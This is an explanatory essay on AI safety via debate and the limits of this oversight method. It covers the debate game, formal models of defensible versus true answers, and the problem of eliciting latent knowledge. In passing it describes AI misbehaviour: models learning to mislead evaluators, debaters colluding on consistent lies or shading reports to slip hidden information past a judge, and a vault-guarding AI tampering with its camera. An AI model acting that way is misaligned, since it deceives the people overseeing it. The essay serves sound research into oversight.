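# Defensible answers and true answers in AI debate

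## The debate game and what it rewards

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue over their answers in front of a judge, who picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, and knows less than either system. Training then rewards the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can still tell which side has the better argument.

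The need for such a method comes from the way developers train AI systems. When a computer can check a result, such as a numerical answer or a program that must pass tests, it can also assign the reward. Much work allows no such check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The finished paper rests on many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and on unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. An expert who reads the paper sees the surprising statistic but not the hundreds of others. The volume of AI output makes checking harder still. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report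 that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. It also found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects now comment less per line of code.

When no automatic test exists, developers usually have people rate a model's outputs, then train the model to produce outputs they rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure trains models merely to sound truthful. Wen and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when the people giving it have less skill or time than the task demands.

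### How the game runs

Debate entered this discussion in 2018, when three researchers at OpenAI proposed it as a way to extend human judgment. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began from a ladder of difficulty. Some tasks a person can do. Others a person cannot do but can judge, such as a robot's backflip. Harder still are tasks where an answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the person to notice until somebody points it out. The criticism may have a flaw of its own, which somebody must point out in turn, and so on up. Two systems that criticise each other can climb as many rungs as the question needs. The rules are short:

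1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. Since human time is limited, a separate model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the training debates. The debaters learn by self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. One network can play both sides in many debates, and training makes it more likely to repeat the moves that led to wins. As Alice gets better at finding flaws, Bob needs to give answers in which she can find fewer.

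After training, a user can ask the system a question and take its opening answer without running a debate. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described more careful uses, such as letting the system debate itself a thousand times before it answers, or having the user judge a debate. Taking only the opening answer requires the least work, but then no opponent is present to object to any habits that training has built into it.

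The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Now Alaska looks right, until Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind, Alice resigns and Bali wins. The judge may have felt sure at each stage, but was sure of Alaska only because a fact was missing. The debate therefore ends when a debater has no more replies worth making, rather than when the judge feels confident.

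The debate left out almost everything that could be said about the two places. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) draws some of the rest as a tree in which every branch is a debate that might have happened. On one branch, Alice objects that Bali is far too hot, Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Alice loses there too. A strong debater foresees this and opens with the passport objection because it offers the best chance of winning. When it fails, the judge has reason to think that the other objections would have failed as well, so one line of argument can stand for the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches a single game between two Go professionals learns something about who is stronger without being able to evaluate the moves. The same reasoning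 explains why a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, since switching concedes that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice overlooks a decisive objection to Bali, the judge can't learn of that objection from the failure of the passport argument. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gave the example of a debater who claims that there are no black swans. If a black swan exists but the opponent is too weak to find it, the false claim goes unrefuted.

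Debate in practice has moved some way from the 2018 paper that introduced the idea. At that time the game could be tested only on images of handwritten digits, because language models could not yet hold a debate. Theorists have since rewritten the rules several times. In Li and colleagues' version, Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims, and Bob either disputes one of them or shows that the whole depends too delicately on its parts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems in the roles of solver and critic, with a weaker model as judge. The critic only attacks the solver's answer and offers none of its own. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has put such an oversight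 protocol into production.

### Lying and refuting a lie

The proposal rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A game they played informally at OpenAI best illustrates their reasoning. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters may say anything, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a certain small rectangle is its green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog and cannot admit to a cat's eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that there would then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another story. Each of his lies has to fit the surrounding facts, and Alice chooses which facts to challenge him on. Her own statements fit together without effort because they describe the same picture. Irving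 and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie against an opponent who knew how to play.

A photograph is an easy case because the debaters can always narrow the dispute to a pixel that settles it. The authors treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where it does hold, they also hoped that optimal play would lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Play is optimal when neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This definition does not require either debater to tell the truth. Irving and Askell describe optimal play as giving the argument most convincing to a human, and they hypothesize that such play results in true and useful answers. Much of the later theoretical work examines when this hypothesis is correct. For example, Kovařík and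 Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer.

In the 2018 rules, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a wrong one, and both may say Bali if Bali is right. Irving and Askell expected ties to be common between strong players if truth wins, because contradicting a true statement would lose. Irving and colleagues counted the freedom to choose answers as a safety feature because no player has the task of fooling the judge, so training is not designed to teach deception. But a debater may also pass over the true answer for one that is easier to defend.

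Experimenters have mostly assigned debaters their answers rather than letting them choose. Even in the 2018 digit experiment, one player had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, because the point was to see whether truth had the advantage. Michael and colleagues also assigned answers to people debating reading-comprehension questions. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, correct half the time, while the judge asks questions. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe a version closer to the original, called open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other must argue the opposite side.

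The term "honest debater", which comes from these experiments, can mislead. In a research paper, it means the debater arguing for the correct answer. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, likewise define honesty as outputting correct answers. Neither usage depends on what the debater believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, that lying in the ordinary sense requires the speaker to disbelieve what they say. A debater can be honest in the technical sense without being sincere, that is, without believing what it says. It can also argue sincerely for a wrong answer.

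### True, believed and defensible answers

A question put to a debater can have three different answers. The true answer is the correct one, whether or not anyone can show that it is correct. The believed answer is the one the debater thinks is most likely to be correct. The defensible answer is the one most likely to win against a strong opponent, given the judge and the rules.

Suppose a town clerk asks Alice and Bob which of three wells has made people ill. It was the north well, but somebody swapped the labels on two sample bottles, so the laboratory report names the south well. Nobody knows about the swap. Alice thinks it was probably the east well because of where the patients live. If she says so, Bob can answer "south" and show the report to the clerk, who trusts laboratory reports. The true answer is north, the answer Alice believes is east, and the defensible answer is south, which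 a debater trained to win gives.

Alice's reward depends only on what the judge will accept. With the same report and the same clerk, she would have received the same reward for her answer if the labels had been right and the south well really was to blame, or if she had sincerely suspected that well all along. But if the judge were an epidemiologist who knew how to read a map of cases, "east" might win.

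Alice's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, J(q, a, s), where q is the question, a the pair of answers and s the list of statements. Neither the correct answer nor Alice's opinion is an input to J, so they can affect her reward only through s. The correct answer affects what evidence exists for a debater to produce, and a debater's opinion affects where they look for it. Although the judge is instructed to favour "the most useful true thing", the reward still depends on what the judge believes is true.

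A trainer who could reward truth directly would already have the correct answers and would not need a debate. Sincerity is also hard to reward directly. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly, but rejected the idea because there is no prior definition of honesty to check them against, and two debaters who are no longer rivals could agree on a consistent set of lies.

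In some games, the defensible answer and the true answer are the same. For example, two strong programs can debate which move is best in a Go position by playing the game out and scoring it by the rules. A move is best if it leads to the best result against best play, and it is defensible on the same condition, because the rules that judge the debate also define success. A program that plays perfectly and knows it will also believe that this move is best. Irving and colleagues took much of their confidence from this case, describing the Go program AlphaZero as their own model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

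When the judge is human, the scoring rules no longer define what is true, and the three answers can differ. A debater may believe something false. It may have good grounds for a belief but be unable to support it with statements the judge can check, in which case it loses by arguing sincerely. Or the judge may start with a false belief that no available argument will change. Wen and colleagues found a related gap outside debate. When they trained a question-answering model on correctness alone, its answers were right more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and human evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure.

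## How the winning answer is chosen: a formal model

In the example of the three wells, a debater trained to win names the south well because an argument for any other well would fail. Kovařík and Carey model this kind of foresight mathematically, which lets them calculate how far the winning answer is from the true one. The model begins with a set of possible worlds and a probability for each. Each question is about the world, and a function τ (tau) gives every answer's distance from the truth, which is 0 for a correct answer. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the distance might be how dissatisfied the diner would be. The game follows the 2018 rules but settles some details they left open. A world is drawn at random, and both debaters see all of it. Each commits to an answer without seeing the other's. After the arguments, the judge runs one experiment, such as checking a single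 fact about the world, and then assigns the rewards. The answer with the higher reward becomes the outcome, with ties broken at random. The outcome's distance from the truth is called the debate error.

To predict which answers the debaters will choose, we must first analyse the argument that follows. During that argument, both debaters know the world, the question and both answers, and they hear everything the other says, so they are playing a game of the same kind as chess. Any such game has a value, which is the reward that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent from rising. Perfect players can therefore work out in advance how the argument over any pair of answers would end. This makes the choice of answers a matrix game. Its table has a row for each answer Alice could give and a column for each answer Bob could give, and each cell contains the reward Alice would get if both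 then argued as well as possible.

Alice chooses a row by comparing these rewards. The table doesn't include her opinion or the function τ, which only grades the outcome afterwards, so the true answer wins only if the available arguments favour it. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every optimal way of playing it gives an error of zero, and ε-truth-promoting if every optimal way gives an error of at most ε. By default they measure the error in the worst possible world, but they also consider the average error.

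### Feature debate

To get numerical results from the model, Kovařík and Carey studied a simple version called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is a number that depends on some of them. At each turn a debater reveals one fact not yet revealed. After N turns each, the judge's final belief is the average of the correct answer over all the worlds that fit the revealed facts. Alice's reward is the distance from Bob's answer to this belief minus the distance from her own, so she gains by answering closer to it.

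For example, the question might ask for the average of four independent facts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The actual values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the true answer is 0.75. The list also contains many facts irrelevant to the question. The judge counts each unknown fact as one half, so the judge starts with a belief of 0.5.

Suppose each debater may make one statement. Alice answers 0.75 and Bob answers 0.5. Alice reveals one of the 1s, which raises the judge's belief to 0.625. Bob reveals the 0, which brings it back to 0.5. If Bob speaks first, the belief falls and then rises, and the debate still ends at 0.5. Bob's answer matches the final belief exactly and Alice's misses it by 0.25, so Alice loses 0.25. The matrix game for three possible answers looks like this:

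| Alice's reward | Bob answers 0.5 | Bob answers 0.625 | Bob answers 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice answers 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Alice answers 0.625 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Alice answers 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |

The first row is Alice's best choice whatever Bob does, and Bob is in the same position, so both answer 0.5 even though they can see that the truth is 0.75. The judge therefore can't use their agreement to tell whether the answer is right.

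When each side makes two statements, the side that wants a higher belief reveals two 1s. The other side reveals the 0, then stalls by revealing something irrelevant, because the only relevant fact left is another 1. The judge's belief ends at 0.625, which becomes the winning answer. When each side makes three statements, they reveal all four facts and the judge's belief ends at 0.75.

In this example the judge's final belief does not depend on who speaks first, but in general it can, because the second speaker has the last word. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those that lie between the belief the judge reaches when the debater arguing for the lower answer speaks last and the belief the judge reaches when the debater arguing for the higher answer speaks last. The speaking order is random, so all answers in this range do equally well on average, and any answer outside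 it does worse. The worst error under optimal play is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range.

If the correct answer depends on at most N facts, a debate with N statements each is truth-promoting, because either debater could reveal all the relevant facts alone and defeat an opponent who gave a false answer. Four statements each are therefore enough for the four-fact question in every world. Three were enough in the world above because the debater arguing for the lower answer had a reason to reveal the 0. If all four facts had been 1, that debater would have revealed none of them, and the judge would have reached 0.875 instead of 1 after three statements each.

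### Questions that short debates get wrong

A debate may need as many statements as there are relevant facts, and stopping even one statement short can lead to a very large error. Kovařík and Carey constructed three kinds of question that show how this happens.

Some questions require much more evidence on one side than on the other. Suppose a debater claims that ten facts, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, are all 1, and the claim is true. The debater has to reveal all ten facts to prove it, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing new ones. After five statements each, the judge has seen five of the ten facts and gives the claim a probability of 1/32, so a debater does best by answering 1/32 when the correct answer is 1. The error is larger if each fact can take any value between 0 and 1 and the claim is that all of them are exactly 1. The judge then considers the claim practically impossible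 until seeing the last fact, so stopping one statement short produces the maximum error of 1.

Other questions leave the judge undecided or unstable until the end. One example is whether an odd number of the facts are 1. If each fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's belief stays at exactly one half while any fact is unrevealed. Unless one debater can reveal everything alone, the only optimal answer is one half, which is wrong in every world because the truth is always 0 or 1. If the judge instead expects nearly every fact to be 0 but the debaters keep revealing 1s, the judge is confident after each revelation that no more 1s are coming. The judge's belief therefore swings between near 0 and near 1, and whoever speaks last decides the outcome.

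Debaters can also waste time. One fact may reveal an unlikely problem with a true claim, while another shows that the problem has an equally unlikely fix. Together, the two facts leave the claim as likely as it was before. But once Bob reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the claim drops to zero, and Alice has to use a statement to reveal the fix. If each problem takes several facts to explain away, Bob can use up Alice's statements much faster than his own, and the judge relies on a first impression that may be wrong.

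Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the order of speaking matters. If reversing the order changes the debaters' rewards a great deal, the range of optimal answers is wide and the worst error is at least half the width of that range, so the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. Passing the check proves little, because a debate can give the same wrong answer in either order. When each debater makes one statement, the four-fact debate ends at 0.5 whoever speaks first, which is off by 0.25.

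Short debates do better when the evidence has a convenient structure, for example when each fact is independent evidence on a yes-or-no question, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by some amount, and both debaters present their strongest evidence. The order of speaking makes no difference, and there is one optimal answer. Its error depends on the evidence that nobody had time to present. If that evidence is equally strong on both sides, it cancels out and the answer is exactly right.

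A short debate favours the side whose evidence comes in a few large pieces. Suppose the odds start even, one report makes "yes" eight times as likely relative to "no", and six other reports each halve the odds. All the evidence together gives "yes" a probability of about 0.11. With one statement each, the judge sees the strong report and one weak one, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the winning answer is 0.8. The answer falls to 0.67 with two statements each and reaches 0.11 only with six. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge knows that no remaining report is stronger than the last one its side presented. The judge can also end the debate early once the losing side could no longer catch up.

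The other favourable case limits how much each fact can matter. Each statement reveals one binary digit of a fact, such as whether its value lies in the upper or lower half of the scale. If each fact can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, either debater can settle the most important digits first, whatever the opponent does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error then shrinks as the debate gets longer. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is at most 1/8 after each debater has made nine statements and 1/32 after twenty-five, even if the answer depends on infinitely many facts.

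An experiment by Irving and colleagues, which inspired feature debate, gives some idea of the size of the gap in a less artificial case. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four and 59.4% with six. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, and the one defending a wrong digit had to name it in advance, the correct digit won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six. So in about one image in nine, some wrong digit was easier to defend than the right one even with six pixels. The wrong digit was usually an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so a debater could not rule out an 8 by showing a dark spot where the 8 would have had a line.

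### What the judge makes of the choice of facts

The classifier had learned from randomly chosen pixels and treated the debaters' pixels in the same way. Similarly, Kovařík and Carey's judge knows the true probabilities and calculates perfectly, but does not consider why a debater revealed one fact rather than another. A judge that did consider this could do better in the four-fact example. With two statements each, one debater reveals two 1s, while the other reveals the 0 and then something irrelevant. The second debater would have revealed the last relevant fact if it were a 0, so the judge can conclude that it is a 1 and arrive at 0.75 a round earlier.

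Economists have studied what happens when nobody draws this conclusion. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) considers two advocates who can withhold observations but cannot falsify them. One fifth of the observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows an equal number of 4s, an audience that averages what it sees arrives at 6.5, even though every observation is true. In their model, the distortion disappears if each observation has its own slot, which stays empty when the advocate withholds it. The advocate who wants a high number then has few 9s to show and leaves most slots empty, and with many observations the average settles at 5. The stalling debater in the four-fact example has the same problem, since an irrelevant statement uses up a turn without changing the judge's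 view.

When the judge picks one answer outright instead of settling on a number, the true answer can lose every time, even if the evidence for it is only slightly weaker. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who know the truth and a judge who ignores the fact that they select their evidence. Each piece of evidence raises the judge's confidence in an answer, but evidence for the true answer may be slightly weaker. The debaters answer one after another. If they agree, the judge accepts their answer and rewards one of them at random. If they disagree, they argue for long enough that the side with the stronger evidence wins. Suppose the true answer has the weaker evidence and the first of two debaters gives it. The second can agree and have an even chance of the reward, or give the false answer and win for certain. The first debater foresees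 this and gives the false answer, and the second does best to agree. This happens even if both slightly prefer the judge to be right, and it holds for any even number of debaters.

Better judging rules can reduce the errors that arise when debaters choose which facts to show. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000), which predates AI debate, analyses a question that depends on five facts, each favouring one of two sides. The right verdict goes to the side with the majority, but the listener has time for only two facts. Neither debater can lie. There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If one side speaks alone and wins by showing any two facts in its favour, the verdict is wrong in 10 of them. The best rule for a single speaker reduces this to 4, and the best rule when one side speaks and the other replies reduces it to 3.

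All five facts count equally, but this last rule specifies which facts count as a reply to which. For example, if the first debater cites fact 1, only fact 2 defeats it. A debater who replies with fact 3 loses, having in effect admitted that fact 2 favours the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein thought that people reason this way too. They asked students to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok with evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, although the evidence from each city was equally good.

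### Claims that stand until someone refutes them

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a procedure with no mistakes. The first debater lists three facts that he claims favour his side, and the second debater wins only by showing that one of them does not, so the listener checks at most one fact. If the first side has a majority, it can give a list that nobody can refute; otherwise, every list contains an error that the opponent can point out. The improvement comes from letting a debater claim more than the listener could check and treating the claim as true unless the opponent refutes it.

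The same change fixes the four-fact example. Alice states the values of all four facts at once, Bob challenges one, and the judge checks it. The answer 0.75 with the correct list survives every challenge. Any other answer requires at least one false entry or a mistake in simple arithmetic, and Bob will find it. Feature debate does not allow this because its debaters can only reveal facts one by one. Kovařík and Carey considered this an important limitation and thought that high-level claims were probably critical to debate's success. The game with the photograph of a cat or a dog already relies on such claims. Alice can state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If Bob knows that she is wrong, he can use his only pixel to expose her, so if he doesn't use it, he admits that she is right.

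A theorem from the 2018 paper shows how much such claims can achieve in principle. It concerns PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question (no faster than a fixed power of the length), even if the time required grows exponentially. Solving such a problem may take far longer than any judge has. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a judge working in polynomial time under whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the correct answer. A judge with the same amount of time and only one adviser, who supplies evidence for the judge to check, can solve only the problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

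The proof takes a few lines. Any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten in this form: is there a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement such that, and so on, a simple final test succeeds? Alice makes the statements and Bob makes the replies, so the correct answer is "yes" exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob replies. Correct answers and winning answers therefore have the same definition, as in Go.

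Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16. Suppose Alice says there are seven, with four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. These counts add up to seven, so at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob picks the second. Alice now has to split that range too, and she claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again picks the second range. After two more steps Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that it is not. Each step halves the range, so a range of a trillion numbers needs only about 40 steps. The judge does some addition and tests one number. Alice can avoid losing only by giving the right total at the start.

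Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of such a debate the judge has to read. In their procedure, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For essentially every problem that debate can solve, the amount of reading grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,000 facts are 1. In feature debate, one debater would have to reveal all 1,000 before the judge could move away from one half. If Alice can write down after each fact whether the running count is odd or even, the judge needs to read about 13 bits, ten to find the step Bob points to and three to check it.

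True and defensible answers coincide in this model because of strong assumptions about the debaters and the judge. The debaters need unlimited computing power to find the winning statement at every turn. Li and colleagues note that the 2018 guarantee holds only for such debaters, since a weaker Bob might not be able to tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. The judge must be designed for the problem in question and apply the final test without error. Irving and colleagues offered the result only as an analogy for debates judged by people, and said that human judges might not be good enough.

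The judge must also trust the debate enough to accept a claim because nobody disputed it. In the prime example, the judge never learns how many primes there are from 1 to 8 and has to accept Alice's figure because Bob did not dispute it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on how debate could work with a fallible judge, questions whether people would do this. A person may judge each claim on its merits without assuming that the debaters could support it. In that case, according to the essay, the argument for debate covers only problems in NP, and the later rounds serve to expose dishonest arguments rather than to solve harder problems. In feature debate, even a judge who never miscalculates ends up at the wrong answer, because the judge learns only from the facts revealed and cannot rely on a claim that nobody has refuted.

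### Lies, side effects and limited knowledge

Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of feature debate because lying never helps a debater. If Bob misstates a fact, Alice can point it out, and the judge can check that one fact and penalise him. This works only if the judge can check the facts. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves a result about rival debaters who can say anything without penalty. However cleverly the judge interprets what they say, they may settle into a babbling equilibrium, a pattern of play in which the judge does no better than by ignoring them. So without checkable facts, competition between the debaters does not by itself guarantee that the judge learns anything.

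Debate error also measures only the answer, but a debate can influence a judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a procedure in which Alice reports a long series of probabilities and Bob can object to any that are too far off. Small deviations do not affect who wins, so Alice can shade her reports slightly in one direction to convey information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues point out that debaters can likewise choose which true claims to present and how to order and frame them. Even a perfectly truth-promoting debate could therefore leave the judge with a slanted view of other matters.

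The debaters in the model see the whole world, so their beliefs are always true. Two debaters who answer 0.5 in the four-fact example know that the answer is wrong. Kovařík and Carey suggest extending the model to debaters who see only part of the world, which would suit questions about what people want. A debater's beliefs would then affect its answer, but only by changing which arguments it expects to hear. Suppose each side can make one statement, and Alice mistakenly thinks that all four facts are 1. She believes the correct answer is 1, but she expects the judge to see one 1 and no 0, and so to settle on 0.625. She therefore answers 0.625, which is neither what she believes nor the truth. Bob, who knows about the 0, answers 0.5 and wins.

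## Knowledge that has no argument the judge can follow

In feature debate, a debater can show the judge every fact it knows if the debate lasts long enough. But people and AI systems know many things they could not lay out fact by fact. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people over physics problems. They work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step, as in a proof or a calculation, or by generalizing from data, as a doctor does after seeing thousands of patients. Debate can check the steps of a proof, but it is probably a poor way to check what somebody has learned from data.

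Barnes and Christiano think that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check. The expert's own argument is short because it uses concepts the layperson lacks. The expert may trust those concepts because they have worked before, and may be unable to derive them from anything simpler.

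Barnes gave an example from physics when Daniel Filan interviewed her for the podcast AXRP. Some problems can be solved either by tracking energy or by adding up forces. One debater says that tracking energy usually gives the right answer, the other says that adding up forces does, and each has only experience as evidence. In principle they could settle this by repeated halving, as in the debate about the number of primes, with Alice stating how often her approach worked in each half of the problems she has seen. But a model that has picked up a habit from its training data has no record of how often it worked, so Alice can't state the figures and Bob can't tell which half to dispute.

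Training a debater to win therefore rewards it for replacing an answer it knows from experience with one it can break into steps. Irving and colleagues suggested that this might not be a great loss, since people may not want answers that nobody can explain. They added that a model that gives such answers may be less trustworthy, and that if the delay is acceptable, waiting for an explainable answer would still bring most of the benefit. Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, want a method that brings out anything a model knows. For example, if a model recommends a plan because of a consequence that people would dislike, the model knows about that consequence but its overseer does not.

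### Where explanations fail

A judge who lacks the concepts in an argument can sometimes check it anyway. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to four statements:

1. A certain forgetful functor has the free functor from sets to groups as its left adjoint.
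2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the last. A judge with some basic mathematics can see that the last follows from the others without knowing what a functor is, so Bob wins. Alice can't then reject an earlier statement, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

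The method works because the words obey fixed rules. An experienced programmer who says that a piece of code will be hard to maintain is using a concept that has no such rules. Bob can ask what makes the code hard to maintain, and Alice can point to some long functions, but plenty of code with long functions is easy to maintain, so the judge has no procedure for getting from the functions to the conclusion. Irving and colleagues note that people reason with informal concepts like this all the time, and they consider debates that depend on such concepts challenging to hold.

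Debate is also difficult when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. In the example of the three wells, Alice suspected the east well because of where the patients live. Suppose the clerk starts with even odds on the east well, and each of ten patients' addresses multiplies those odds by 1.5. One address raises the probability to 60%, but ten independent addresses raise it to 98%, or odds of about 58 to 1. Bob could still truthfully say of each address that it proves very little. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how strong each point is, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its strength was overstated. Alice could also summarize all the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary.

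They expect this to work when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. If all ten patients live in one household, their addresses are little more than one piece of evidence, and the probability is close to 60% again. Alice and Bob would then agree about every address but disagree about how the addresses are related, and examining a single address would not settle that disagreement.

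The clerk must also accept that odds multiply. If the clerk has never learned probability theory, Alice's 58 to 1 is only a number she has announced, and she would first have to convince the clerk that her method is sound. People can at least look up probability theory, but Irving and colleagues think it plausible that an advanced system's arguments would depend on methods of reasoning that no human knows yet. A debater might be unable to show that such a method is reliable.

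Randomness can mislead a judge who understands every step. Debaters can also use the halving method to settle the result of a long simulation, provided each step has only one possible outcome. But suppose the question is where a walker ends up after 100 steps, each equally likely to go left or right. Alice describes a walk in which every step goes right. Any step the judge inspects looks ordinary, but the chance of all 100 going right is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Bob can expose the problem by counting the steps in each direction. For a simulated epidemic or economy, there may be no such count. Bob could show an equally plausible run that points to a different decision, but this reply would work just as well against an honest, typical run. Irving and colleagues left the problem open. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the simulation checkable in theory, but they doubted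 that real systems could learn to play that game.

Finally, the debaters may be unable to show the judge their evidence. If both debaters saw a coin land heads but the judge will never see the coin, they cannot usefully debate how it landed. The game of debating whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog works only because each debater can reveal a pixel to the judge and cannot fake its colour.

### Inaccessible information and the human simulator

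Many facts that matter to people resemble the hidden coin. A model that predicts a colleague's next remark may contain a detailed picture of what the colleague is thinking. A trainer can compare the predicted remark with the real one but can't compare the picture with the colleague's actual thoughts. Researchers call such a fact inaccessible information. Information is accessible if the trainer can check it, or if a model that learns to give checkable answers also gives this information without extra training. The figure on a bank statement is accessible, but the amount of money someone really controls may not be. Similarly, the correctness of an argument may be inaccessible even when the trainer can check that it convinced the judge.

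Ignoring inaccessible information can put people at a disadvantage. A company that based every decision on tests of easily measured results would erode whatever it didn't measure, such as customers' goodwill and code quality. Competitors that paid attention to those things would overtake it. The same might happen to people who acted only on what their AI systems could prove to them, if other AI systems acted on all the information they had.

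*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training a model to answer questions about inaccessible facts could fail if the training rewards answers for being consistent and plausible. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a model to predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somehow. The trainers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

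The trainers can teach the reporter only from cases in which people know what happened. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator takes what the model has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

When the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there and the question is whether the diamond is there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Training does not favor the translator. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. A debater trained to win resembles the human simulator, but it predicts what the judge will believe after also hearing an opponent.

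Christiano and colleagues considered whether debate could close the gap. They assumed that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope, so that AI assistants honestly explain everything they discover and human knowledge grows much faster. The reporter could then learn from harder cases. But the system that guards the vault learned by gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a network's internal numbers to fit data. Reaching the same knowledge through steps people understand might take far more computation. Similarly, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that explains why a protein folds as it does. The guarding system might then tamper with the camera in a way that depends on physics no assistant has explained.

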